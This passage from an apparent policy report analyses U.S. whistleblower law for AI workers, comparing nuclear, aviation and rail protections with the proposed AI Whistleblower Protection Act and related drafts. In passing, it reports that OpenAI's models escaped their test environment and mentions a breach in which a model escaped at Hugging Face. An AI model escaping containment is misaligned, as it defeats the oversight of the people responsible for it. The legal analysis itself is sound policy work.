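A worker who suffers retaliation usually has to bring the case herself, and under most federal laws she can win little more than her job back, lost pay and some compensation. In the nuclear industry, the government can also fine the employer and ban a manager from the industry. Like the engineer with the pathogen results, nuclear and aviation whistleblowers tend to warn about physical danger, whereas finance law mostly protects people who report lost money.

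### Testimony about nuclear law

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), companies that hold or seek an NRC licence, and those companies' contractors. It also covers the Energy Department and many of its contractors. The section, titled *Employee protection* in the U.S. Code, forbids these employers to punish anyone who "testified before Congress" about "any provision (or proposed provision)" of that Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Congress added the clause in 1992.

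The words in brackets let a nuclear engineer tell a committee that the law is too weak. Suppose a bill would amend the Atomic Energy Act to require a second backup pump at every reactor. An engineer could testify that her plant needs one, and section 211 would protect her even if the plant had broken no rule. Most whistleblower laws would treat the same testimony as a policy view unless she could show a serious and specific danger.

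This matters more for AI, where many of the rules under discussion are still bills. If an AI law copied the clause, the pathogen engineer could testify in favour of a licensing bill and explain from experience why she thought it necessary, without first having to satisfy the *Chambers* factors.

The clause refers to proposed changes to two named Acts. AI has no founding statute to amend, so an AI version would have to cover any proposed federal law on AI safety. The clause also leaves unclear whether an idea counts as "proposed" if the witness is the first to suggest it. A drafter could avoid that dispute by protecting testimony on whether a new law is needed.

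Section 211 is also a poor model because it mentions testimony but not private briefings, which is how most information reaches Congress. Its clause on Congress protects someone who "testified", while a later clause on agency proceedings adds "or is about to testify". An employer that fired a worker the day before her hearing could cite this difference to argue that she was not yet protected. She would then have to rely on a catch-all clause for people who assist in any other action to carry out the law's purposes. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), a ruling by the NRC's hearing judges, protected activity must "implicate safety definitively and specifically".

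### How the NRC punishes retaliation

The Labor Department decides whether a nuclear worker gets her job back. The NRC separately enforces its own rule, *Employee protection* (10 CFR 50.7, 2011), under which a company that retaliates can face a fine or lose its licence. The NRC (2007) clarified that it can fine contractors and subcontractors too.

In 2017 a contract worker at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida filed a safety concern during a refuelling outage, and then lost the assignment. The NRC (2019) proposed a $232,000 fine for the plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, and barred a former executive from NRC-licensed work for five years after concluding that he had deliberately given investigators incomplete and inaccurate information. According to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A worker is fired after raising a health and safety concern*,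 he had also created a phony journal to justify the dismissal. The company said it would not contest the fine, which was tiny for a business of its size. The ban probably worries other managers more, since it falls on the manager personally.

The NRC's largest recent attempt to fine an employer for retaliation, *In the Matter of Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020), failed. The NRC's staff ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, to pay $606,942 because they believed it had punished two employees, Michael McBrearty and Beth Wetzel, for raising safety concerns. A licensing director at TVA had accused colleagues, including these two, of harassing her. After TVA's lawyers investigated, the utility put both on paid leave. McBrearty left for another job after 83 days, and TVA later dismissed Wetzel.

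The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board threw out most of the case in November 2021. Section 211 covers only changes to an employee's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", and the board held that neither an investigation nor paid leave makes such a change. It left Wetzel's dismissal for a hearing but called the evidence so far "scant". Five days later the staff withdrew the entire penalty, as the board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) records.

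Courts may reject the board's reading. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical words in a civil rights law and held that a transferred worker need show only some harm, not significant harm. But an AI law should not leave the question to the courts. An AI company could suspend the pathogen engineer on full pay, cut off her access to the test results and wait three weeks until the model was on sale. The board contrasted section 211 with the False Claims Act, which expressly protects workers whom an employer suspends, threatens or harasses. An AI law could use that list and add retaliatory investigations.

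### The ban on gag clauses

The NRC was once much more tolerant of agreements that silenced workers. The Washington Post's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989) reported that the commission had known about one such agreement and did not object. Critics called the payments made under such agreements hush money. Senator John Breaux, who chaired a subcommittee looking into them, said they might have undermined nuclear regulation.

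A similar 1986 agreement between a worker named Macktal and the contractor Brown & Root included a paragraph restricting what he could tell government agencies about possible violations of the law. In 1989 the Secretary of Labor struck out that paragraph but upheld the rest, so Macktal remained bound by a settlement he wanted to escape. The Department of Labor's *Order Disapproving Settlement and Remanding Case* (1993) then rejected the settlement and reopened his case.

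The NRC's rule now forbids any employment agreement or settlement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity, which includes testimony to Congress. A matching ban in the Code of Federal Regulations covers companies licensed to handle nuclear material. The word "discourage" makes the ban unusually strong, because the NRC can act against a clause before anyone tries to enforce it.

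In 2024, the NRC cited Holtec, the owner of Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant north of New York City, over its severance agreements, although it found no evidence that the terms had stopped anyone from speaking. Zambito (2024) reported in *Feds* that at least seven workers had signed the agreements, which restricted them from testifying voluntarily against the company and required them to tell Holtec if a government agency contacted them. Holtec changed the wording for future agreements.

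The approval requirement that OpenAI's staff alleged in 2024 was harsher than Holtec's terms, but no agency could have cited OpenAI for discouraging a briefing to a senator. The NRC also reviews some settlements before they can do harm, and it has a template letter for confirming that it has checked a mediated settlement for restrictive terms.

Nuclear workers should check the current text of rule 50.7 before relying on it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 sets of changes to its regulations, including changes to the part that contains this rule, according to Power Magazine.

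### The Energy Department's contractors

The Energy Department has a separate rule, 10 CFR Part 708, for the companies that work at its sites. Contractors run all but one of its 17 national laboratories, several of which work on frontier AI. A physicist at Los Alamos who tests whether a model can help design a weapon would therefore normally be a contractor's employee rather than a civil servant.

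Part 708 suits a private briefing better than section 211 does. It protects an employee who discloses to "a member of Congress" information that she reasonably believes reveals a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, or serious mismanagement. It separately protects taking part in a congressional proceeding. However, the employee has only 90 days to complain, compared with three years under the general contractor laws, and she usually cannot pursue the same complaint under another law at the same time. She would also need to keep classified information out of an ordinary briefing.

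### The aviation law's "Federal Government"

The aviation law is the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), which Congress passed in 2000. It protects an employee who gives "the employer or Federal Government" information about an alleged violation of a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule or another federal law on aviation safety. It also protects an employee who is about to give that information, if the employer knows. This would cover an engineer whose manager found a senator's meeting invitation in her calendar, if a senator counts as part of the "Federal Government".

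AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, protects employees who give their employer or the federal government information about air safety violations. In ordinary English, the federal government surely includes a senator. But most AIR21 disputes concern reports to the employer or the FAA, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a briefing to a legislator qualifies.

An employer could argue that Congress names itself when it wants to protect such briefings. Around the end of 2020, Congress enacted three relevant laws within about ten days. In the Congressional Research Service's compilation, the antitrust provision protects reports to the "Federal Government", while the anti-money-laundering provision lists members and committees of Congress separately. The third law revised AIR21 and kept "Federal Government". The employee could reply that a general phrase doesn't exclude Congress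 merely because another law names it. She has the better argument, but she won't need it if she sends the FAA the same information on the same day.

A drafter could easily have prevented the dispute with wording like that in the railway safety law, 49 U.S.C. § 20109. That law protects an employee who gives information about a suspected safety violation to "any Member of Congress, any committee of Congress", or the Government Accountability Office. A separate clause protects an employee who reports a hazardous condition in good faith, even if the condition breaks no rule.

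| Law | Main subjects | How it describes Congress | Private briefing to a senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, section 211 | Nuclear safety violations, and existing or proposed nuclear law | "testified before Congress" | Uncertain |
| Energy Department, Part 708 | Substantial violations, dangers and mismanagement | "a member of Congress" | Covered |
| Aviation, AIR21 | Violations of aviation safety rules | "Federal Government" | Probably covered |
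| Rail, section 20109 | Violations of rail safety law, and hazardous conditions | Members and committees | Covered for violations |

The rail wording still leaves out legislators' aides, whom an AI law could add by copying New York's section 740.

### Boeing's engineers before and after 2020

Until the end of 2020, AIR21 covered only airlines ("air carriers") and their contractors and subcontractors. The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2015) has the old wording. To be covered, an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer would have had to show that her employer was an airline's contractor.

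Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the gap in the law. Congress rewrote the law on 27 December 2020, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. OSHA, which enforces it, now lists aircraft manufacturers and designers among the employers it covers, along with their contractors and suppliers. An AI law should also cover contractors and suppliers, since outside testers and data companies may see a problem before the developer's own staff.

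Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to warn that exhausted staff were making mistakes and to recommend stopping the production line. Boeing did not stop it, and Pierson retired that August. He testified before a House committee in December 2019, after both crashes, when Boeing could no longer fire him. Boeing denied that conditions at the factory had caused the accidents.

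Sam Salehpour still worked at Boeing when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024. He said that workers had forced together sections of the 787's fuselage that did not fit properly, and that when he objected, managers told him to "shut up". He said they also excluded him from meetings and moved him to another aircraft, and that one threatened him with violence. Boeing defended the 787's safety and said that it prohibited retaliation. Two months later, the same subcommittee asked Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, about retaliation against people who spoke up, and he said he knew it happened.

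The treatment Salehpour described began while he was complaining inside the company, long before he went to the Senate. A law that protected only briefings to Congress would have protected him too late. AIR21 also protects internal reports, which is one of its most useful features as a model for AI staff.

### The confidential system that NASA runs

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

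The FAA created a reporting programme the following year, and soon asked the space agency NASA to run it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the person for more detail.
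3. NASA removes the name and returns the part of the form that carried it, stamped with the date as proof of the report.
4. NASA adds the anonymised account to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, it sends an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can fix it.

In return, the FAA offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and it has not found her in violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

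The system receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received more than two million in all. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Researchers can search the database for patterns that no single airline would notice, but they cannot use it to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

The main weakness of NASA's reporting system is that NASA can pass on a warning but can't ground an aircraft or make a manufacturer respond. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American captain reported to NASA that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported that the nose had dipped unexpectedly. The public learned of these reports only when journalists found them after the second crash.

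A named legislator who receives a briefing can press the company for an answer, but may need the kind of identifying detail that NASA removes. The pathogen engineer would gain little from an anonymised database entry with the release three weeks away.

### What would work without an AI regulator

Several features of these laws do not depend on a licensing agency. Congress could protect testimony on proposed AI laws, name its members and committees as protected recipients of disclosures, as the rail law does, cover suppliers, and void clauses that discourage a briefing. Section 211 also forbids the NRC and the Energy Department to delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the employee who raised it has a retaliation case pending. An AI law could similarly require any agency that receives a warning to examine it immediately, even if it is not yet known why the company fired the person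 who gave it.

AIR21's list of subjects would be much less useful. The law protects reports of violations, which works reasonably well in aviation because the rules are detailed. For example, federal rules require an airliner to remain controllable after almost any single failure in its flight controls. The software behind the 737 MAX crashes could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Boeing engineer who worried about that sensor could have pointed to a safety standard, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. No federal rule sets a test that a model must pass before release, so an AI engineer with an equally serious worry might have nothing to cite. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act help somewhat by making large developers follow their own published frameworks, but a company can write a weak framework.

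The NRC's punishments are also hard to copy for AI companies. A nuclear company can't run a reactor without a licence, so it has to take the commission seriously, and a ban on licensed work can end an executive's career. AI companies need no such licence. Congress could still let the Labor Department fine companies that retaliate, and agencies could refuse them new contracts. Losing government work would matter to a company with large Pentagon deals, but hardly at all to one that sells only to the public.

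### A confidential reporting body for AI

A reporting body could spread warnings between competing companies. When OpenAI's models began escaping their test environment, a confidential report could have prompted other developers to check their own systems at once, and the sender would not have needed to accuse anyone of breaking the law. Staff may be more willing to describe a near miss than to go to Congress, and legislators could use the anonymised reports to decide which questions to ask.

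The strongest objection is that the body could not itself protect AI engineers from their employers. A pilot reports partly because the FAA might otherwise suspend her licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and mainly fears her employer, which a regulator's promise would not bind. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, in which the railway companies agree not to discipline workers for reported close calls. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the largest freight railways promised to join, but most held back because they wanted to keep the power to discipline repeat offenders. AI companies would probably raise similar objections, so Congress would have to pass a law protecting employees from dismissal and from lawsuits over NDAs and trade secrets.

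Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, whereas only six people might have seen the pathogen results. The body could hold back unusual reports until it had several like them, but that would delay the most alarming warnings. It would also collect descriptions of dangerous capabilities and weak security from every major developer, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies. It should refuse the most sensitive technical details and ask only where the records are.

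The choice of host also affects trust. Pilots trusted NASA because it did not regulate them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the right expertise, but its new ties to the White House might deter people. People would be more likely to trust a body with its own budget and a director whom the President could not easily dismiss.

Companies might also use the new body to keep their staff away from Congress. A manager could tell employees to send every concern there, then cite that policy to dismiss anyone who went to a senator instead. The law creating the body should therefore make reporting to it optional and forbid employers from punishing people who choose to go to a legislator. With those protections, a confidential system would be well worth trying for near misses and recurring faults, though an engineer with three weeks to stop a release would still do better to call a congressional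 committee.

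## Bills in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal law written specifically for people who work on AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Ted Lieu (D) introduced the House version, *H. R. 3460* (2025), the same day. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

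Neither bill had moved beyond its first committee by June 2026. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed that only one of the 23 members of the Senate's health and labour committee had co-sponsored the bill, and LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB3460* listed no action in the House after the first day. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that more than thirty senators belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection, so the slow progress probably doesn't reflect hostility to the idea. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

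Suppose the pathogen engineer works in Texas for a private company with no federal contract. No existing law clearly protects her if she briefs legislators, so the bill would help her more than it would help her colleagues in New York.

### What an employee could report

The bill protects reports on three subjects. It calls the first two "AI violations" and the third an "AI security vulnerability".

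- A violation of federal law that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that happens in the course of it.
- A failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- A lapse in security that could let someone steal, or otherwise acquire, a model at or beyond the state of the art.

The security category is the easiest to satisfy. A worker need not show that a theft is likely, that it would hurt anyone or that the company broke a rule. William Saunders's 2024 testimony that hundreds of engineers could have taken OpenAI's best models would fit it almost exactly. But the definition covers people getting hold of a model, not a model escaping on its own. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach would need the danger category, unless the same vulnerability would also have let someone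 steal the model.

The danger category would help the Texas engineer most, because her company has broken no rule. The words "may pose" might also lead courts to accept slightly more uncertainty about a risk, though courts would probably still apply the *Chambers* factors to decide whether a danger is "substantial and specific".

She would have difficulty with the condition about the company's response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say that this condition has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They write for two nonprofits that want Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill. They fear that workers would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, that courts would need years to settle what "appropriate" means, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even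 a cosmetic one. They would remove the condition from the bill.

The bill requires only a reasonable belief that an AI violation has occurred, so the fear about proof is somewhat overstated. The condition also creates a timing problem, which seems more serious. Managers can hardly have failed to respond to a danger nobody has told them about. If the engineer emailed her supervisor on the day of the test and was fired for it, the company could argue that she had described a danger but no failure to respond. It could argue the same if she went straight to a senator. She would reply that preparing to release a model without a working safeguard is itself a failure to respond.

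An employee's position improves greatly once her managers have read the report and not acted on it. So in practice, the bill's wording may push workers to tell the company first, without clearly protecting them when they do.

### Who would be protected, and when they speak to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so both a data scientist at a bank and a researcher at OpenAI could use it. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. The maker of an office assistant might invoke this exclusion, but a frontier developer could hardly claim that it covers the company's latest model.

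An "employer" under the bill is someone who pays the individual for work. If OpenAI hires a testing firm and one of the firm's employees briefs Congress, the bill stops the firm from dismissing her for it, but does not stop OpenAI from ending her access to its models, because OpenAI never paid her.

Like SOX, the bill protects information given to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" but does not mention aides. A separate clause protects anyone who assists an investigation by Congress, which would cover an interview with committee lawyers if the committee had begun an inquiry. Protection for a call to a member's personal aide would be less certain unless Congress copied New York's wording.

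The bill's list of protected recipients does not include state legislators or city councils, but it may include other state officials. SOX refers to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, and the bill omits the word "Federal", so a report to California's Attorney General should qualify if it concerns a danger or a federal violation. The bill also protects reports to supervisors and to colleagues with authority to fix the problem.

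The bill does not protect a worker who only wants to argue for a new law, because it has no clause like the one in nuclear law that protects testimony on proposed legislation.

### The word "lawful"

The bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information. An employer could argue that a briefing was not lawful because it broke an NDA or revealed a trade secret.

The NDA argument is weak. Breaking a contract is not usually a violation of law, and another clause bars any contract from waiving or altering the bill's protections. Allowing a company to defeat those protections with an NDA would circumvent that clause.

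Trade secrets are a bigger problem because federal law does forbid some disclosures of them, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies only to someone reporting a suspected "violation of law". S. 1792 defines a poor response to a danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't make that response illegal. So if the Texas engineer explained the company's secret training method to a senator while warning of a lawful release, the company could sue her under trade secret law and argue that the same breach meant her act was not "lawful". She could avoid this by leaving the method out. Congress could solve the problem for everyone by adding one sentence that extends the immunity to any disclosure the bill protects.

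A document taken with a colleague's password would raise the same difficulty, and there the employer would have the better argument.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would need to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation.

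The bill appears to give workers years to act. It bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing a lawsuit until the later of the six-year and three-year deadlines. The bill doesn't say so, and on a literal reading either deadline could end the claim. However, the ten-year limit would never matter under the literal reading, which supports theirs.

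All three limits apply only to the lawsuit. A worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline for that complaint. It instead adopts "the rules and procedures" of the aviation law, AIR21, which give a worker 90 days. SOX uses the same procedure but extends the deadline to 180 days. S. 1792 makes no such change, so a court would probably apply the 90-day limit. The longer limits would still determine how long a worker who had complained in time could wait before suing.

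The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, says employees would have at least three years to bring a claim. An employee who relied on that and waited six months to complain to the Labor Department could lose the claim. Congress should write a deadline into the bill. If it passes unchanged, employees should file within 90 days.

A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation, and her legal costs. There would be no fine for the company and no reward for the worker.

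The bill also voids any agreement that would force her into arbitration before she could seek these remedies. It is less clear about arbitration started by the company, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. The ban on retaliation covers harassment and the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee could argue that it also covers a punitive claim over a protected briefing. But the text does not mention lawsuits by employers, and a judge might hesitate to read it that broadly.

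### The amendment to the defence bill

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route in June 2026. Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, and members attach unrelated measures to it. According to the Congressional Record, the two senators submitted Amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, on 24 June, along with several hundred other amendments submitted that day. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means senators could call it up later but had not approved it.

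Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They also say the amendment strengthens the bill by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

The Senate's bill then stalled when Senate leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. A new text followed in the House, the U.S. Congress's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its titles on procurement and research list no section on AI whistleblowers, but an employment protection would fit more naturally in a later title or in the final division, "Other Matters". An AI worker cannot count on new protection from the defence bill unless the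 clause is in the version that the President signs.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte also included whistleblower terms in a 269-page discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Legislators use discussion drafts to get comments before introducing a bill. Section 113 of the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) copies most of S. 1792, including its remedies, ban on waivers and reliance on aviation procedure. The draft therefore has the same problem with the 90-day deadline.

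In the draft, an "AI violation" means only a violation of federal law. The draft drops the separate category for stolen models and the clause about responding to dangers, and instead protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the two paragraphs of federal law that contain most of the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA).

Those words could matter a great deal to the Texas engineer because the WPA's list includes a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of how anyone responded to it. If the draft applies that list to company staff, it would protect her better than S. 1792 does. But the WPA paragraphs refer to federal employees and applicants, so her employer would argue that a company engineer cannot make a disclosure "under" them. The reading that protects her is more sensible, since civil servants already have the WPA and the words would otherwise add very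 little. Still, drafters should spell out the most important category in the law instead of relying on a cross-reference.

The draft would also give workers more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year and comply with it. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and could not knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk in their reports on new models. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If the engineer's company had promised an outside review and cancelled it, she could report a breach of federal law without relying on the danger category.

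The draft would also create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department's AI centre. The centre's director must review reports from companies but only "may" review those from the public, so an employee who used the channel might wait a long time for an answer.

### Bills that followed the September warnings

Newer proposals that could help staff indirectly include the Banks and Gillibrand bill on large defence contractors, which Vincent reported in October, and the ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed in September. An older proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still before the House in August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include terms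 on containing models.

If Congress passed any of these together with S. 1792, a company's breach would become a federal violation that its staff could safely report. A new duty without a ban on retaliation would be much less useful to them, because the company could still fire them for reporting a breach.

### One warning under each text

A Texas engineer tells a senator that her company's model failed its biological test, that managers shelved her report and that release is three weeks away. She reveals no trade secrets, and the company has broken no current law.

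| Text | Would it protect her? | Main argument for the company |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 | Probably, because managers knew of the danger and did nothing | Further filtering or a later review was an appropriate response |
| Amendment 6115 | Probably, if its terms match S. 1792 | The same |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if it extends the WPA's danger category to company staff | The WPA's list applies only to federal employees |

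She should keep a copy of her own email to her managers, if company rules allow it, because it shows that they knew.

### What advocates want to change

Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but find three gaps in them.

The bills help only people who have already spoken. They make an NDA unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure, but a researcher who is still deciding may not know that, or may not want to test it in court. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by penalizing companies for the agreement itself, even if it silences nobody. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose similar wording for AI, covering any agreement that staff "could reasonably" understand as restricting a protected report. This would include an agreement that makes an exception for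 reports to government agencies but doesn't mention Congress.

The second gap is in protection for outside testers, including unpaid academics, because the bills cover only people a company pays. The proposed remedy would protect anyone whom a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. That would include METR's staff, but not an independent researcher who probes a public chatbot without an agreement.

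A third problem is that the bill's double back pay may not cover lost equity. Engineers at Anthropic have median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues. If a court counts only salary, double back pay could fall far short of what a dismissed engineer loses. The bill already forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which should stop a company from cancelling a former employee's vested shares. Protection for unvested shares is less certain, and one California court has held that stock options are not wages. A one-line amendment could add equity to the definition of back pay.

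Gitau and colleagues have a longer list, and some of it would help a person who briefs Congress more than others:

- **Timing.** Courts would presume retaliation if the company acted within 90 days of the disclosure, as California law does, and the company would have to rebut it.
- **Visas.** A worker who lost her immigration status through retaliation could receive permission to work, and protection from removal, for up to two years at a time while her case continued.
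- **State law.** The bill would protect reports that a company had broken a state AI law, such as SB 53.
- **Refusal.** It would also protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague make a disclosure.
- **Penalties.** The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and managers who retaliated on purpose could go to prison.
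- **Going public.** Workers could speak publicly if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

The visa proposal addresses a threat that double back pay does not. The fines would also give companies a stronger reason not to fire whistleblowers, since a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $200 million for one dismissal, far more than any likely award of back pay.

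The prison terms are harder to defend. The draft allows up to five years if the worker had disclosed a danger, even where nobody used or threatened force. Gitau and colleagues expect the threat to deter managers but rarely lead to prosecution. But it would give companies a strong reason to fight the whole bill, and the workers the draft is meant to protect would gain more from a clear deadline and a simpler danger category.

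### Objections

Leaks are the obvious worry for employers. OnLabor accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and argues that the bill respects it while covering more workers and more subjects than California's SB 53. The list of recipients supports that view, since an employee could take her warning to Congress, to officials or to certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or a competitor. Some risk remains because legislators can reveal a secret in a hearing without legal consequences. The proposal to protect some public disclosures would increase that risk. Gitau and colleagues already exclude classified information, but Congress would also need to exclude technical details that could help an attacker.

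Employers could fairly complain that parts of the bill are vague. It covers a violation of any federal law "committed during" the development of AI, which might include unpaid overtime on a training team. It also covers security lapses that "could potentially" let someone acquire a model, which could include almost any lapse. An engineer who feared dismissal for poor work might report a weak password and claim protection, although the company could still dismiss her if it showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without her report. The Great American AI Act draft sensibly drops "committed during". Vagueness about an "appropriate" response, by contrast, mostly hurts workers.

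Business groups opposed California's SB 53 partly because they saw no need for a special whistleblower law for AI. Against the federal bill, S. 1792, they could add that states have now passed their own laws. That argument is reasonable for New York, whose general whistleblower law already protects much of what S. 1792 would, but New York's law doesn't protect an engineer in Texas. S. 1792 also has no clause overriding state law, so a New York worker could probably rely on both.

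Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI looked for some hidden benefit to the industry in S. 1792 and found none. "At most, it doesn't go far enough," he said on *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the bill.

The Great American AI Act draft is harder to support because it also contains the three-year ban on state AI laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state law would remove the only safety standards AI companies have, leaving staff with no violations to report. The draft partly addresses this by creating federal standards, but it gives developers a year to publish their frameworks, which would leave a gap if the ban took effect immediately.
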